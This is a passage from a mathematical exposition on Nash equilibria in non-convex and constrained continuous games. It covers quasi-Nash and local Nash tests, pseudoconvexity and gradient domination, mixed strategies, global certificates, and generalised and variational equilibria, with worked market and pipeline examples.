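f_i(x_i* + d, x*_-i) ≈ f_i(x*) + ⟨∇_i f_i(x*), d⟩ + ½⟨d, H_i d⟩.

At a quasi-Nash equilibrium in the interior of the action set the gradient is zero, so the last term decides whether the cost rises or falls. This gives two tests:

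- At an interior local Nash equilibrium, every H_i is positive semidefinite, meaning that ⟨d, H_i d⟩ ≥ 0 for every d. Otherwise some player could gain by a short step in a direction where the cost curves downwards.
- If every H_i is positive definite, meaning that ⟨d, H_i d⟩ > 0 for every non-zero d, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Every sufficiently short step then raises the cost of the player who takes it.

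In *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014), Ratliff, Burden and Sastry proved both results for a setting that includes curved and infinite-dimensional action spaces. They call a point that passes the second test a differential Nash equilibrium. When each action is a single number, the tests reduce to the sign of one second derivative per player, and *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) states them in this form. For the cost −x², the second derivative at 0 is −2, so 0 is not a local minimum. On the diagonal of the two-player game, player 1's second derivative is 2 and player 2's is −2, so no interior point of the diagonal is a local Nash equilibrium.

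The tests leave some cases undecided. For example, x⁴, −x⁴ and x³ all have zero first and second derivatives at 0, but x⁴ has a minimum there, −x⁴ has a maximum, and x³ has neither. Such cases are rare in zero-sum games without boundaries. According to *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All' Zero-Sum Continuous Games* (2020), in almost every such game, each local Nash equilibrium is strict and has no others nearby. A game designed with a particular symmetry may still be an exception.

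In ordinary minimisation, a positive definite Hessian at a stationary point also ensures that there are no other stationary points nearby. This isn't true in games. Ratliff and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people, Betty and Sue, who control the heating in adjoining rooms. Their costs are

f_1 = ½u_1² − u_1u_2 and f_2 = ½u_2² − u_1u_2,

where the first term stands for energy use and the second for the heat that passes between the rooms. Each person's best response is to match the other's choice, so every point with u_1 = u_2 is a Nash equilibrium. Both own second derivatives equal 1, so all these points are differential Nash equilibria, yet they form an unbroken line.

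The game Jacobian explains this. Its diagonal blocks are the own-action Hessians, which the tests for a local Nash equilibrium use. Whether an equilibrium is isolated also depends on the off-diagonal blocks, which describe how one player's slope changes with another player's action. For Betty and Sue, the Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its determinant is zero. If it were invertible, the inverse function theorem would rule out other solutions nearby. Replacing u_1u_2 in Betty's cost with au_1u_2, for any a other than 1, makes the Jacobian invertible and leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium. Ratliff and colleagues also show that when the game Jacobian at a differential Nash equilibrium is invertible, a game with small smooth changes in the costs has exactly one differential Nash equilibrium close to the original. This matters in applications because modeled costs are never exact.

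### What changes at the boundary

The second-order tests above apply at points where every player can move in all directions. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) states the positive definite test for unconstrained games and gives separate conditions for games with constraints. At a quasi-Nash equilibrium on the boundary, positive definite own-action Hessians are still sufficient for a local Nash equilibrium, because the first-order term is never negative for a permitted step. But a local Nash equilibrium on the boundary need not pass the semidefinite test. For example, the cost −x² has its minima at the two ends of the interval, where its second derivative is −2.

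The market gives a fuller example. Suppose that firm 1 still has a licence for at most 3 units and that producing q1 units now costs it 10q1 − 1.5q1², so each additional unit costs less to produce than the one before. Firm 2 still produces for free. Firm 1's total cost function, which is production cost minus revenue, becomes

f_1(q1, q2) = −½q1² + (q2 − 2)q1.

This is no longer convex in q1, since its second derivative is −1. Firm 2's best response is still (12 − q1)/2, and the VI has three solutions:

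| Outputs | Slope of firm 1's cost | Firm 1's profit | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 4 | 0 | Nash equilibrium |
| (8/3, 14/3) | 0 | −3.56 | Quasi-Nash only |
| (3, 4.5) | −0.5 | −3 | Local Nash equilibrium |

At (8/3, 14/3), firm 1's loss is the largest possible given firm 2's output. At (3, 4.5), firm 1 loses 3, and producing slightly less would increase the loss. Cutting output by d units would change the loss to 3 + ½d − ½d², so firm 1 would have to cut by more than one unit to reduce it, and its best response is to shut down.

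The second derivative at (3, 4.5) is negative, but for short steps the slope of −0.5 matters more. In general, curvature matters only in directions that the action set permits and in which the slope is zero. Pang calls the set of these directions the critical cone of the player's problem. If the action sets have flat sides, as intervals and boxes do, a solution of the variational inequality is a local Nash equilibrium when ⟨d, H_i d⟩ > 0 for every player i and every non-zero d in that player's cone. At (3, 4.5) firm 1's cone contains only the zero vector, so firm 1 meets this condition automatically. At the corner (1, 1) of the two-player game, player 2 can move left and the slope is zero, so player 2's cone contains that direction. The curvature along it is negative, so the corner is not a local Nash equilibrium.

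The curvature of the boundary also matters. Suppose a player chooses a point (u, v) in the unit disc at cost −u − ¼v². At (1, 0) the critical directions point straight up and down, and the cost curves downwards along both, but the player can't follow them without leaving the disc. Moving along the circle instead reduces u by about ½v², which raises the cost by more than the −¼v² term lowers it, so (1, 0) is a local minimum. Pang's version of the test accounts for this by adding the second derivatives of the constraints to the own-action Hessian, weighted by their Lagrange multipliers (the rates at which the player's cost would fall if the constraints were relaxed).

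Passing these tests does not rule out a large deviation that lowers a player's cost, at the boundary or inside it. The derivatives at a point depend only on the cost near that point, so they would be the same even if the cost were much lower elsewhere. Ruling that out requires information about the whole action set. Ratliff and colleagues regard checking for a Nash equilibrium as intractable in general, and they propose their tests as a practical substitute because the tests need derivatives at only one point.

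### Why engineers wanted the concept

Pang and Scutari developed the idea for games in which the usual existence theorems fail. Their 2012 paper, *Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games*, applies it to radios that share a frequency band with its licence holders. These secondary users listen for the licence holders' signals, then transmit on the channels that seem free. Each user chooses how long to listen, how strong a signal must be to count as activity, and how much power to put into each channel. Longer listening reduces both false alarms and missed signals but leaves less time to transmit.

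Each user wants to maximise its own data throughput, but the total interference that users may cause to the licence holders is limited. To enforce this limit without central control, Pang and Scutari introduce a price π, and each user pays π times the interference. Users take the price as given when they choose, and it can be positive only if total interference has reached the limit.

This game lacks the properties that usually guarantee an equilibrium. A user's throughput is not concave, or even quasi-concave, in its own choices. The interference limits involve products of transmission power and the probability of missing a signal, so the permitted choices don't form a convex set. The price also has no upper bound known in advance. Weaker concepts of equilibrium were already available, but Pang and Scutari objected that the conditions guaranteeing such equilibria exist were too abstract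 to check in a realistic model.

They therefore combined all the users' first-order conditions and the condition on the price into a single variational inequality (VI). Its unknowns are the users' choices, the price, and a multiplier for each user's own non-convex interference limit. These unknowns range over a convex set, although the users' original action sets are not convex. A quasi-Nash equilibrium in this original sense is a solution of the enlarged VI. The prefix "quasi" means that any Nash equilibrium must be among the solutions, provided that the constraints satisfy a mild regularity condition. Without such a condition, a true minimum may have no multipliers.

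Pang and Scutari proved that a quasi-Nash equilibrium exists whenever the users' technical requirements can be met, and that at least one user transmits at every such equilibrium. They also found that designs based on these equilibria could more than double throughput under heavy interference, compared with earlier designs that did not optimise listening and transmission together. This shows that quasi-Nash equilibria are useful in engineering, but a user might still gain by deviating from one.

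In this game, a quasi-Nash equilibrium also guarantees that no user can gain by changing only its power allocation, only its thresholds, or only its listening time. A user may still gain by changing several of these at once. For example, a player with the cost −uv gains nothing at (0, 0) by changing u or v alone, but lowers the cost by increasing both.

### Is a quasi-Nash equilibrium a sensible solution?

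One argument in favour, made by Arefizadeh and Nedić, appeals to bounded rationality, an idea they trace to a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. Players who can't search their whole action set tend to settle for an option that is better than the nearby alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues describe similar players as myopic agents. If firm 1 only considers changing its output by a few per cent, it may well stay at (3, 4.5) and keep losing money.

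This argument supports only local Nash equilibria. A player at 0 with the cost −x² can lower it with any small move, so even a very limited search would lead the player away from 0. To defend quasi-Nash equilibria in general, we have to assume that players respond only to the slope of their cost, or that they ignore very small reductions in it.

The second assumption can be made precise. Suppose that player i's derivative changes by at most L per unit of the player's own movement. At a quasi-Nash equilibrium, the first-order condition then gives

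f_i(x_i* + d, x*_-i) ≥ f_i(x*) − ½L‖d‖²

for every permitted step d. A player who moves a distance of at most r can therefore save at most ½Lr². For the cost −x², L is 2, so a step of 0.1 saves 0.01. If changing an action has a fixed cost greater than that, a player limited to such steps has no reason to move. The bound says little about longer steps, since it grows with the square of the distance.

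The other main argument for quasi-Nash equilibria is that one always exists in a game with continuous derivatives and bounded convex action sets, even if the game has no Nash or local Nash equilibrium. Kosohorská and colleagues consider the concept useful when a local Nash equilibrium doesn't exist or takes too much computation to find. It also describes what one can hope to get from an algorithm that uses only first derivatives, because such an algorithm can't distinguish a minimum from a maximum once the slope is zero.

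The main objection to quasi-Nash equilibria is that a player may be at the maximum of their own cost, even though they are trying to minimise it. A second-order test removes such points, but it can also remove every solution. In the game where player 2 wants to be far from player 1, the quasi-Nash equilibria are exactly the points of the diagonal, and player 2 could gain by a small move from any of them. Therefore, unless players can randomise, no solution concept can both guarantee a solution in all such games and exclude points where a small move helps.

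How serious the objection is depends on the game. If only one player's cost is non-convex, only that player's cost needs to be checked over the whole action set. If the player chooses a single number from an interval, a plot of the cost will usually show whether another choice would do better. If the player controls thousands of variables, the second-order test may be the strongest check available, and a point that passes it is a local Nash equilibrium but may not be a global one.

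## Can the equivalence hold without convexity?

The equivalence can hold without convexity for some cost functions. The proof for convex games uses convexity only to show that a player who meets the first-order condition is playing a best response. The weakest assumption that could replace convexity in this step is that, given the others' actions, every action that meets the first-order condition minimises the player's cost. This assumption is of little use for checking a game, since one would have to know the minimum already. It is more useful to look for properties of the cost function that imply it and are easier to recognise. If a cost function has none of these properties, one can let the players randomise or test individual solutions for global optimality.

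### Pseudoconvex costs

Cavazzuti and colleagues proved that the equivalence holds when every player's cost is pseudoconvex in that player's own action. A differentiable function f is pseudoconvex if ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0 implies f(y) ≥ f(x), so f can be lower at y than at x only if it starts to fall as one moves from x toward y. If x is the player's current action, the first-order condition makes this inner product nonnegative for every permitted action y, so no permitted action costs less than x.

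Every differentiable convex function is pseudoconvex, by the tangent inequality, but the reverse is false. The function x³ + x on the interval from −1 to 1 has second derivative 6x, so it is not convex to the left of zero. Its slope, 3x² + 1, is always positive, so the first-order condition holds only at −1, where the function is lowest.

This one-player game shows that some textbook statements are too strong. In their lecture notes, Wadia and colleagues write that finding a Nash equilibrium can be posed as a variational inequality "if and only if" the action sets are closed and convex and the costs are convex. They cite Proposition 1.4.2, but it assumes convexity and does not show that convexity is necessary.

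Pseudoconvex costs also arise naturally from convex ones. Suppose the owner of firm 1 in the two-firm market values a profit of P at e^(P/10), so that each extra unit of profit matters more than the last, and the firm's cost is −e^(P/10). When firm 2 produces 4 units, the graph of this cost is an upside-down bell centred on q1 = 4, and the cost is convex only for q1 between about 1.76 and 6.24. But its slope is the slope of the original cost, 2q1 + q2 − 12, times the positive number e^(P/10)/10. Firm 1's first-order condition therefore holds at the same points as before, and (4, 4) is still the only solution and the only equilibrium. The same argument works for any convex cost and any transformation of it with a positive derivative.

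Convexity does become necessary if the other players can tilt the cost freely. Suppose that player i's cost is f(x_i) + ⟨a, x_i⟩, where the vector a depends on the others' actions and could take any value. Pick a point z in the action set and let a = −∇f(z). The total slope at z is then zero, so z meets the first-order condition. For z to be a best response as well, we need

f(y) − ⟨∇f(z), y⟩ ≥ f(z) − ⟨∇f(z), z⟩ for every y in K_i,

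which is the tangent inequality at z. If this is to hold for every z, f must be convex. With the cost x³ + x, for example, a rival who adds −x leaves the player with x³, which has slope zero at 0 although its minimum is at −1. Linear terms of this kind are common in games (the product q1q2 in the market is one), so it is not enough to check the part of the cost that depends on the player's own action alone.

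Pseudoconvexity also gives a weaker guarantee than convexity for approximate solutions. In a convex game, a player who changes strategy alone cannot save more than the VI gap. On the interval from −1 to 1, the cost x³ + 0.001x is pseudoconvex and has a VI gap of only 0.001 at x = 0, but the player can save 1.001 by moving to −1.

### Why quasi-convex costs are not enough

A function is quasi-convex if, on any segment, it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. Equivalently, for every level, the points where the function is at or below that level form a convex set. Every pseudoconvex function is quasi-convex, as Calderón and Cotrina (2023) note in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*. Quasi-convex costs are enough for the best-response proof that an equilibrium exists, but the variational inequality may also have solutions that are not equilibria.

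The cost function x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 is increasing, so it is quasi-convex and has its only minimum at −1. But its slope is zero at 0, so 0 also solves the VI. Adding any positive multiple of x to the cost function, however small, removes this false solution.

If a player's cost f is quasi-convex on an open convex set containing the player's action set, a false solution can arise only where that player's own gradient is zero. Suppose instead that x meets the first-order condition with ∇f(x) ≠ 0, and that some permitted action y has a lower cost than x. By continuity, y′ = y + ε∇f(x) also has a lower cost than x for small enough ε > 0. The first-order condition gives ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0, so ⟨∇f(x), y′ − x⟩ > 0 and the cost initially rises from x towards y′. But a quasi-convex cost can't exceed f(x) on that segment, so no such y exists. In a game with quasi-convex costs, a further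 check is therefore needed only for players whose gradient is zero at the solution.

Aussel and Dutta (2008), in *Generalized Nash equilibrium problem, variational inequality and quasiconvexity*, showed how to avoid the difficulty by building the variational inequality without gradients. The replacement for the gradient comes from the set of actions that are strictly cheaper than the current one,

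L_i(x) = {y_i : f_i(y_i, x_-i) < f_i(x)}.

If the cost is quasi-convex, the set L_i(x) of lower-cost actions is convex and x_i lies outside it, so there is a vector w_i of length one with ⟨w_i, y_i − x_i⟩ ≤ 0 for every y_i in L_i(x). This vector is normal to the set and points away from it. Where the gradient is not zero, the only such vector is the gradient scaled to length one. The construction therefore keeps the gradient's direction and discards its length. Where that length is zero, the gradient-based VI can hold at a point that is not an equilibrium.

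*A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (Bueno, Calderon and Cotrina, 2022) gives a version in which each player's w_i may be any weighted average of these unit normals. A joint action x* is a solution if there is such a w_i for each player and together they satisfy Σ_i ⟨w_i, x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K. When costs are continuous, the set L_i(x*) is open, so if player i had a permitted action z_i with a lower cost, ⟨w_i, z_i − x_i*⟩ would be strictly negative. That would contradict the inequality, so every solution is a Nash equilibrium. For the cost x³, the lower-cost actions always lie to the left, so w = 1 at every point and the only solution is −1.

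The new inequality can also miss equilibria if a cost has flat stretches. Let the cost be x for negative x and zero otherwise, and let the action set be the interval from 0 to 1. Every action in the set then has the same cost, so every one is a best response. But at 0.5, the points on the whole line with strictly lower cost are the negative numbers, so again w = 1, and the inequality fails for a move to the left. Only 0 solves it. On a product set, no equilibrium is lost if the costs are semistrictly quasi-convex. Such a function is quasi-convex and, on any segment between two points with different values, stays strictly below the larger value except at the endpoint with that value.

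### Bounding the saving by the slope

Another approach is to require that a cost be steep wherever it is well above its minimum. In the form that Arefizadeh and Nedić use, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for player i says that for some μ_i > 0 and every action x_i

‖∇_i f_i(x_i, x_-i)‖² ≥ μ_i [f_i(x_i, x_-i) − min over y_i of f_i(y_i, x_-i)].

The expression in brackets is the most the player could save. Arefizadeh and Nedić assume that each player may choose any vector in the space and that the condition holds when the others play their part of a quasi-Nash equilibrium. They prove that the quasi-Nash equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium. Because the action sets have no boundary, every player's gradient is zero at a solution of the VI, so the left side of the condition is zero and no player can save anything.

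The cost x² + 3 sin² x, for example, is not convex, since its second derivative falls to −4 in places. But its slope, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is zero only at x = 0, and the cost satisfies the condition with μ = 1/3. Unlike pseudoconvexity, the condition also covers approximate solutions, because a player whose gradient has length g can lower its cost by at most g²/μ.

The proof does not carry over to action sets with a boundary, where a solution can have a non-zero gradient. Nor does the result itself. Let a single player choose a pair (u, v) at cost (v − u²)². The squared length of the gradient is 4(1 + 4u²)(v − u²)², which is at least four times the cost. Since the minimum cost is zero, the condition holds with μ = 4. Now restrict the player to −2 ≤ u ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ v ≤ 3. At (0, 1) the gradient is (0, 2), which points straight into the permitted set, so

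⟨(0, 2), (u, v − 1)⟩ = 2(v − 1) ≥ 0

for every permitted pair, and (0, 1) solves the VI. The cost there is 1, but at (1, 1), also on the lower edge, it is zero. Without the restriction the player would reduce the cost by lowering v, and the boundary blocks exactly that move.

For action sets with boundaries, the right comparison is with the VI gap. A cost has the gradient domination property if there is a constant C such that, for every x in K,

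f_i(x) − min over y_i in K_i of f_i(y_i, x_-i) ≤ C · max over y_i in K_i of ⟨∇_i f_i(x), x_i − y_i⟩.

The maximum on the right is player i's contribution to the gap, which is zero at every solution of the VI, including those on the boundary. Gradient domination therefore makes every solution a Nash equilibrium and bounds each player's saving by C times the gap. Convex cost functions satisfy gradient domination with C = 1.

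Some non-convex costs have it too, notably in problems where a player acts in stages. Suppose that a player enters a second stage with probability p and, once there, collects a prize of 1 with probability q. The player chooses p and q. The expected cost is −pq, and (0, 0) is a false solution: entering is pointless if the player never collects, and collecting makes no difference if the player never enters. But suppose that with probability ρ > 0 chance places the player directly in the second stage. The player then reaches that stage with total probability m = ρ + (1 − ρ)p, and the cost is −qm. The largest possible saving is

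1 − qm = (1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q(1 − p),

while the player's contribution to the gap is m(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q(1 − p). Since m is at least ρ, the saving is at most 1/ρ times the gap contribution, so the cost has gradient domination with C = 1/ρ. The less often chance puts the player in the second stage, the weaker the bound.

Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning, which adjust action probabilities step by step, rely on bounds of this kind. In a discounted stochastic game, where the players move together through a series of states, each player faces a staged problem like this one once the other players' policies are fixed. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and the players directly choose their action probabilities in each state, then gradient domination holds for every player and the solutions of the VI are Nash equilibria.

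### Letting the players randomise

Suppose player 1 has cost (x − y)² and player 2 has cost −(x − y)², where x and y are their actions, both between −1 and 1. This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so no solution of the VI can be one, but it does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy for player i is a probability measure p_i on the player's action set, and the player's cost becomes the expected cost when all players draw their actions independently. Cavazzuti and colleagues suggest this extension for action sets that are not convex, and it also works for non-convex costs.

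Given the others' measures, let c_i(x_i) be the expected cost of the single action x_i. The expected cost of a mixed strategy is the average of c_i under p_i, which is linear in p_i. The measures also form a convex set, because any weighted average of two of them is another. This is the situation in Nash's finite games, except that there are infinitely many possible actions. The function c_i takes the place of the gradient, and an integral replaces the inner product. The variational inequality becomes

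Σ_i [∫ c_i dq_i − ∫ c_i dp_i] ≥ 0 for all mixed strategies q_1, ..., q_N.

Each bracket is the change in player i's expected cost from switching to q_i, so the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria in mixed strategies. If the action sets are compact and the costs are continuous, at least one such equilibrium exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

False solutions disappear among measures because a small move can shift a little probability directly to a distant action. In the original action set, a player moving from 0 towards 1 must first pass through nearby actions such as 0.01. Among measures, the straight line from "always 0" to "always 1" consists of lotteries between these two actions. Playing 1 with a probability of one per cent therefore achieves one per cent of the saving from switching fully from 0 to 1, whatever the cost of the actions in between. With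 the cost −x², a player who always plays 0 can thus reduce the expected cost at a positive rate, even though the slope at 0 is zero.

In the (x − y)² game, let player 1 always play 0, and let player 2 play −1 and 1 with equal probability. Player 1's expected cost for an action x is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1,

which is lowest at 0. Player 2's cost against x = 0 is −y², which is lowest at −1 and 1, so randomising between these two actions is a best response. Player 1 pays 1 on average, and this is the value of the game.

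There is no other equilibrium. Whatever mixture player 2 uses, player 1's only best response is its mean. If the mean were positive, player 2 would play −1 for certain, which would make the mean negative. A negative mean leads to the same contradiction, since player 2 would then play 1 for certain. The mean must therefore be zero, so player 1 plays x = 0, and against that player 2 uses only −1 and 1.

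Mixed strategies increase the dimension of the problem. A single number is replaced by a measure on an interval, which in general can't be described by a finite list of numbers. If an action has ten components and we allow 21 values for each, a mixed strategy is a list of 21¹⁰ probabilities, or about 17 trillion. Polynomial cost functions can reduce the dimension. In the (x − y)² game, player 2's measure affects the expected costs only through the averages of y and y², so two numbers are enough. But for polynomials in many variables, the number of averages grows quickly, and it is hard to describe which combinations of averages are possible.

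Randomising doesn't remove the need for global minimisation either. Checking that a mixed strategy is a best response requires finding the minimum of c_i over the whole action set, and c_i may have many local minima. Allowing mixed strategies also changes the problem, and a mixed strategy is of little use to a firm that has to build one factory of one size.

### Certificates of global optimality

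One can sometimes prove that a solution is a global minimum by finding a convex function that lies below the cost everywhere and equals it at that solution. If the solution minimises the convex function, it also minimises the cost.

Take the cost with two valleys, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. The square function lies above its tangents, so for any number s

(x² − 1)² ≥ s² + 2s(x² − 1 − s),

with equality where x² − 1 = s. At the global minimum, −1.036, s is about 0.072. Adding 0.3x to the right side gives a parabola that opens upwards, about 0.145x² + 0.3x − 0.150. It touches the cost at −1.036 and has its own minimum there, so no other action can cost less. At the local minimum, 0.960, s is negative and the parabola opens downwards, so it provides no proof.

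Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Global Nash Equilibrium in Non-convex Multi-player Game*, build bounds of this kind into a variational inequality. They assume that the action sets are compact and convex and that each cost has the form Ψ_i(Λ_i(x)), where Λ_i is a list of functions that are quadratic in x_i with constant second derivatives, and Ψ_i is a convex function with a one-to-one gradient. A tangent to Ψ_i with slope σ_i then gives a lower bound on the cost that is quadratic in x_i. The unknowns of the enlarged VI are the actions x_i and the slopes σ_i. They restrict each σ_i to values that make the bound convex in x_i, with a curvature of at least some κ > 0.

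A solution of this VI is not yet a Nash equilibrium. It must also satisfy

σ_i = ∇Ψ_i(Λ_i(x)) for every player i,

which means that each quadratic touches the cost at x. If this holds, x is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, with no restriction to small deviations. If it fails, the quadratic lies below the cost at x and the test says nothing about whether x is an equilibrium. There may also be no permitted values of σ_i at all, so Chen and colleagues advise checking this before solving anything.

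One of their examples, in which two players on a line want to be distance 1 apart, shows how restrictive the test can be. Let both positions lie between −1 and 1, and let both players minimize ((x_1 − x_2)² − 1)². Every pair at distance 1 gives both players the minimum value, zero, and is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The quadratic for player i contains the term σ_i(x_1 − x_2)², and σ_i must be positive, so the term always draws the players together. Every solution of the enlarged VI therefore has x_1 = x_2, where each player's objective is at a local maximum. The test correctly rejects these points, because it would require σ_i = −2. But it cannot confirm any of the equilibria, because they all have σ_i = 0, just outside the permitted range. The proof of optimality would also work with zero curvature, but Chen and colleagues need κ > 0 for their algorithm's convergence rate. They report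 that the algorithm reached global equilibria in experiments on locating sensors and on training neural networks to withstand perturbed inputs.

### Exact search

*Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (Harwood and Papageorgiou, 2025) uses no first-order conditions. Its method also covers shared constraints, for which the target is a special type of equilibrium called a normalised equilibrium. On a product set, this is a Nash equilibrium, and the method minimises the players' total saving V(x), which is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria.

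Computing V(x) requires comparing x with every possible joint action y. The algorithm starts with a short list of such actions and repeats two steps:

1. It finds the x with the smallest total saving when the players may switch only to actions on the list. Since the list leaves out some alternatives, this value is a lower bound on the smallest V.
2. It computes the players' true best responses to that x, which gives V(x) and hence an upper bound. It then adds these responses to the list.

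The algorithm stops when the two bounds are close enough. They converge if the costs are continuous and the action sets compact, even without convexity. If the lower bound is above zero, the game has no equilibrium of the kind sought. In the (x − y)² game without randomisation, player 1 could lower its cost by (x − y)² and player 2 by (1 + |x|)² − (x − y)². The total is (1 + |x|)², which is at least 1, so the method would show that no equilibrium exists.

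Harwood and Papageorgiou tested the method on 600 randomly generated games in which between 5 and 50 firms each decide which of 10 or 20 markets to enter. Each firm has a limited budget, and each market has a capacity limit that the firms share. The method found an equilibrium in every game, within a tolerance of 0.01, usually after one round and rarely after more than ten. Harwood and Papageorgiou call this somewhat surprising because they know of no theorem that explains why all these games have equilibria.

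First-order conditions don't help identify equilibria in these games. One can write a yes-or-no decision as a continuous variable y with the constraint y(1 − y) = 0, whose Lagrange multiplier can have either sign. The derivative of y(1 − y) is 1 at y = 0 and −1 at y = 1, so a suitable multiplier cancels the slope of the cost, whatever it is. As Harwood and Papageorgiou show, every feasible combination of decisions therefore satisfies the first-order conditions.

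The exact method avoids this but requires solving two global optimisation problems in each round. In the market-entry games these are integer programs, and a standard solver handled 1,000 yes-or-no variables. For general non-convex cost functions, even one round may take too much computation.

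## What changes when players share a constraint?

So far, no player's choice has limited what another player may choose. In many applications it does, for example when firms share a pipeline or countries share a limit on emissions. Suppose that the two firms in the market ship their output through one pipeline that carries at most 6 units. The joint set is then the triangle

K = {(q1, q2) : q1 ≥ 0, q2 ≥ 0, q1 + q2 ≤ 6}.

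It is convex, but it is not a product set, because it contains (6, 0) and (0, 6) but not (6, 6).

The old equilibrium (4, 4) no longer fits in the pipeline. At (6, 0), firm 1 produces its monopoly quantity, and firm 2 would like to enter but cannot because the pipeline is full. Neither firm has a profitable move, yet (6, 0) does not solve the VI over K, because the step to (5, 1) stays in K and its inner product with the game gradient (0, −6) is −6.

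The proof that every equilibrium solves the VI fails at the step that adds the players' separate conditions. For the point (5, 1), the sum includes a term for firm 2 moving to 1 while firm 1 stays at 6. Firm 2's condition does not cover that move, because (6, 1) is outside K.

### Generalised Nash equilibria

When the others play x_-i, player i can choose from the set

K_i(x_-i) = {y_i : (y_i, x_-i) is in K}.

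A generalised Nash equilibrium is a joint action x* in K such that, for every player i,

f_i(x*) ≤ f_i(y_i, x*_-i) for every y_i in K_i(x*_-i).

In the pipeline game, every point on the segment from (6, 0) to (0, 6) is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The firms' cost slopes there are −q2 and −q1, so neither firm gains by producing less, and the full pipeline prevents either from producing more. There are no other equilibria, because one with spare capacity would also be an equilibrium without the pipeline, and the only such point, (4, 4), exceeds the pipeline's capacity. The price is 6 and total profit is 36 along the whole segment, but firm 1's profit ranges from 36 to 0.

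An exact reformulation has to use the actions that are available at the solution itself. Let K(x) be the product of the sets K_i(x_-i). Since K(x*) is a product set, the theorem for convex games applies to it. With convex costs and convex sets of available actions, x* is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium if and only if x* is in K(x*) and

⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every y in K(x*).

This is a quasi-variational inequality, a variational inequality whose feasible set depends on the solution. Harker (1991), in *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities*, used this form to study such games. At (6, 0), the set K(x*) contains only the points (q1, 0) with q1 between 0 and 6, so (5, 1) is outside the set and no longer rules out (6, 0) as a solution. But we don't know the feasible set until we know the solution. The projection equation becomes x* = Proj_K(x*)(x* − tF(x*)), where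 the set we project onto changes with x*. Facchinei and Kanzow describe the theory of such problems as far less advanced than that of ordinary VIs.

The quasi-variational form also covers games in which each player has a different constraint, but such games may have no equilibrium even when all objectives and constraints are linear. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example in which players 1 and 2 choose numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, and each wants their own number to be small. Player 1's constraint is x_2 ≥ ½ and player 2's is x_1 ≥ ½. Whenever both constraints hold, player 1 can lower x_1 to 0 without violating its own constraint, which leaves player 2 with no permitted action.

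Some game theorists have objected that a generalised Nash game is not a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote Tatsuro Ichiishi, who called it a "pseudo-game" in 1983 because players must know the others' choices before they know their own options. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the model can still describe outcomes or help to design rules. In one of their examples, nobody plays the game; an operator calculates an equilibrium and uses it to set the transmission power on a bundle of telephone lines.

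### Variational equilibria

A variational equilibrium is a solution of the ordinary VI over the whole joint set K. If costs are convex, every variational equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The proof for product sets still works if we consider only the actions available to each player given the others' choices. If x* solves the VI and player i can switch to y_i, then (y_i, x*_-i) is in K, so inserting it into the VI gives player i's first-order condition for that switch. By the tangent inequality, the switch would not lower player i's cost. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) uses the same substitution. The converse is false because (6, 0) is a generalised Nash equilibrium but not a variational one.

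The convexity of K matters for existence because the Hartman-Stampacchia theorem guarantees a variational equilibrium, and so a generalised Nash equilibrium, when K is convex and compact and F is continuous. *On generalized Nash games and variational inequalities* (2007) proposed solving the VI as a practical way to compute a generalised Nash equilibrium. Harker had already proved a theorem that turns solutions of a VI into solutions of a quasi-variational inequality. Kulkarni (2011), in *Generalized Nash games with shared constraints*, found that the assumptions of Harker's theorem are impossible to satisfy in most games with shared constraints, but that they always hold for a modified quasi-variational inequality with the same solutions as the original.

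In the pipeline game, the only variational equilibrium is (3, 3). The game gradient there is (−3, −3), and its inner product with the step from (3, 3) to any (q1, q2) in K is 3(6 − q1 − q2), which is never negative. At any other point of the segment, a small transfer of output from the firm producing more to the firm producing less violates the VI.

### The post-office example

Cavazzuti and colleagues take a similar example from a 1978 paper by David Luenberger. Two players choose the site of a post office. Player 1 sets the coordinate x_1 and wants the site to be close to (1, 0), while player 2 sets x_2 and wants it close to (0, 1). The costs are half the squared distances:

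f_1 = ½[(1 − x_1)² + x_2²] and f_2 = ½[x_1² + (1 − x_2)²].

Suppose two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2, each at most 0, under the shared constraint x_1 + x_2 ≤ −1. Each player wants to raise their own number to 1 and does so until a constraint stops them. The generalised Nash equilibria are therefore all the points on the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

The game gradient F(x) = (x_1 − 1, x_2 − 1) is strongly monotone, since ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ = ‖x − y‖². On a product set, strong monotonicity would rule out a second equilibrium, but here there are infinitely many, only one of which is variational. F is the gradient of half the squared distance to (1, 1), so the solution of the VI is the point of K nearest to (1, 1), which is (−½, −½).

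### Multipliers and Rosen's weights

Lagrange multipliers show what distinguishes the variational equilibrium. Suppose that the shared constraint is g(x) ≤ 0 with g convex and differentiable, that some point satisfies it strictly, and that no private constraint binds. At a generalised Nash equilibrium, each player has a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 with

∇_i f_i(x*) + λ_i ∇_i g(x*) = 0,

and λ_i is zero if the constraint does not bind. The multiplier is the rate at which player i's cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed for that player alone. The VI over K has a single constraint and hence a single multiplier λ, with F(x*) + λ∇g(x*) = 0. A variational equilibrium is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium at which all players can have the same multiplier.

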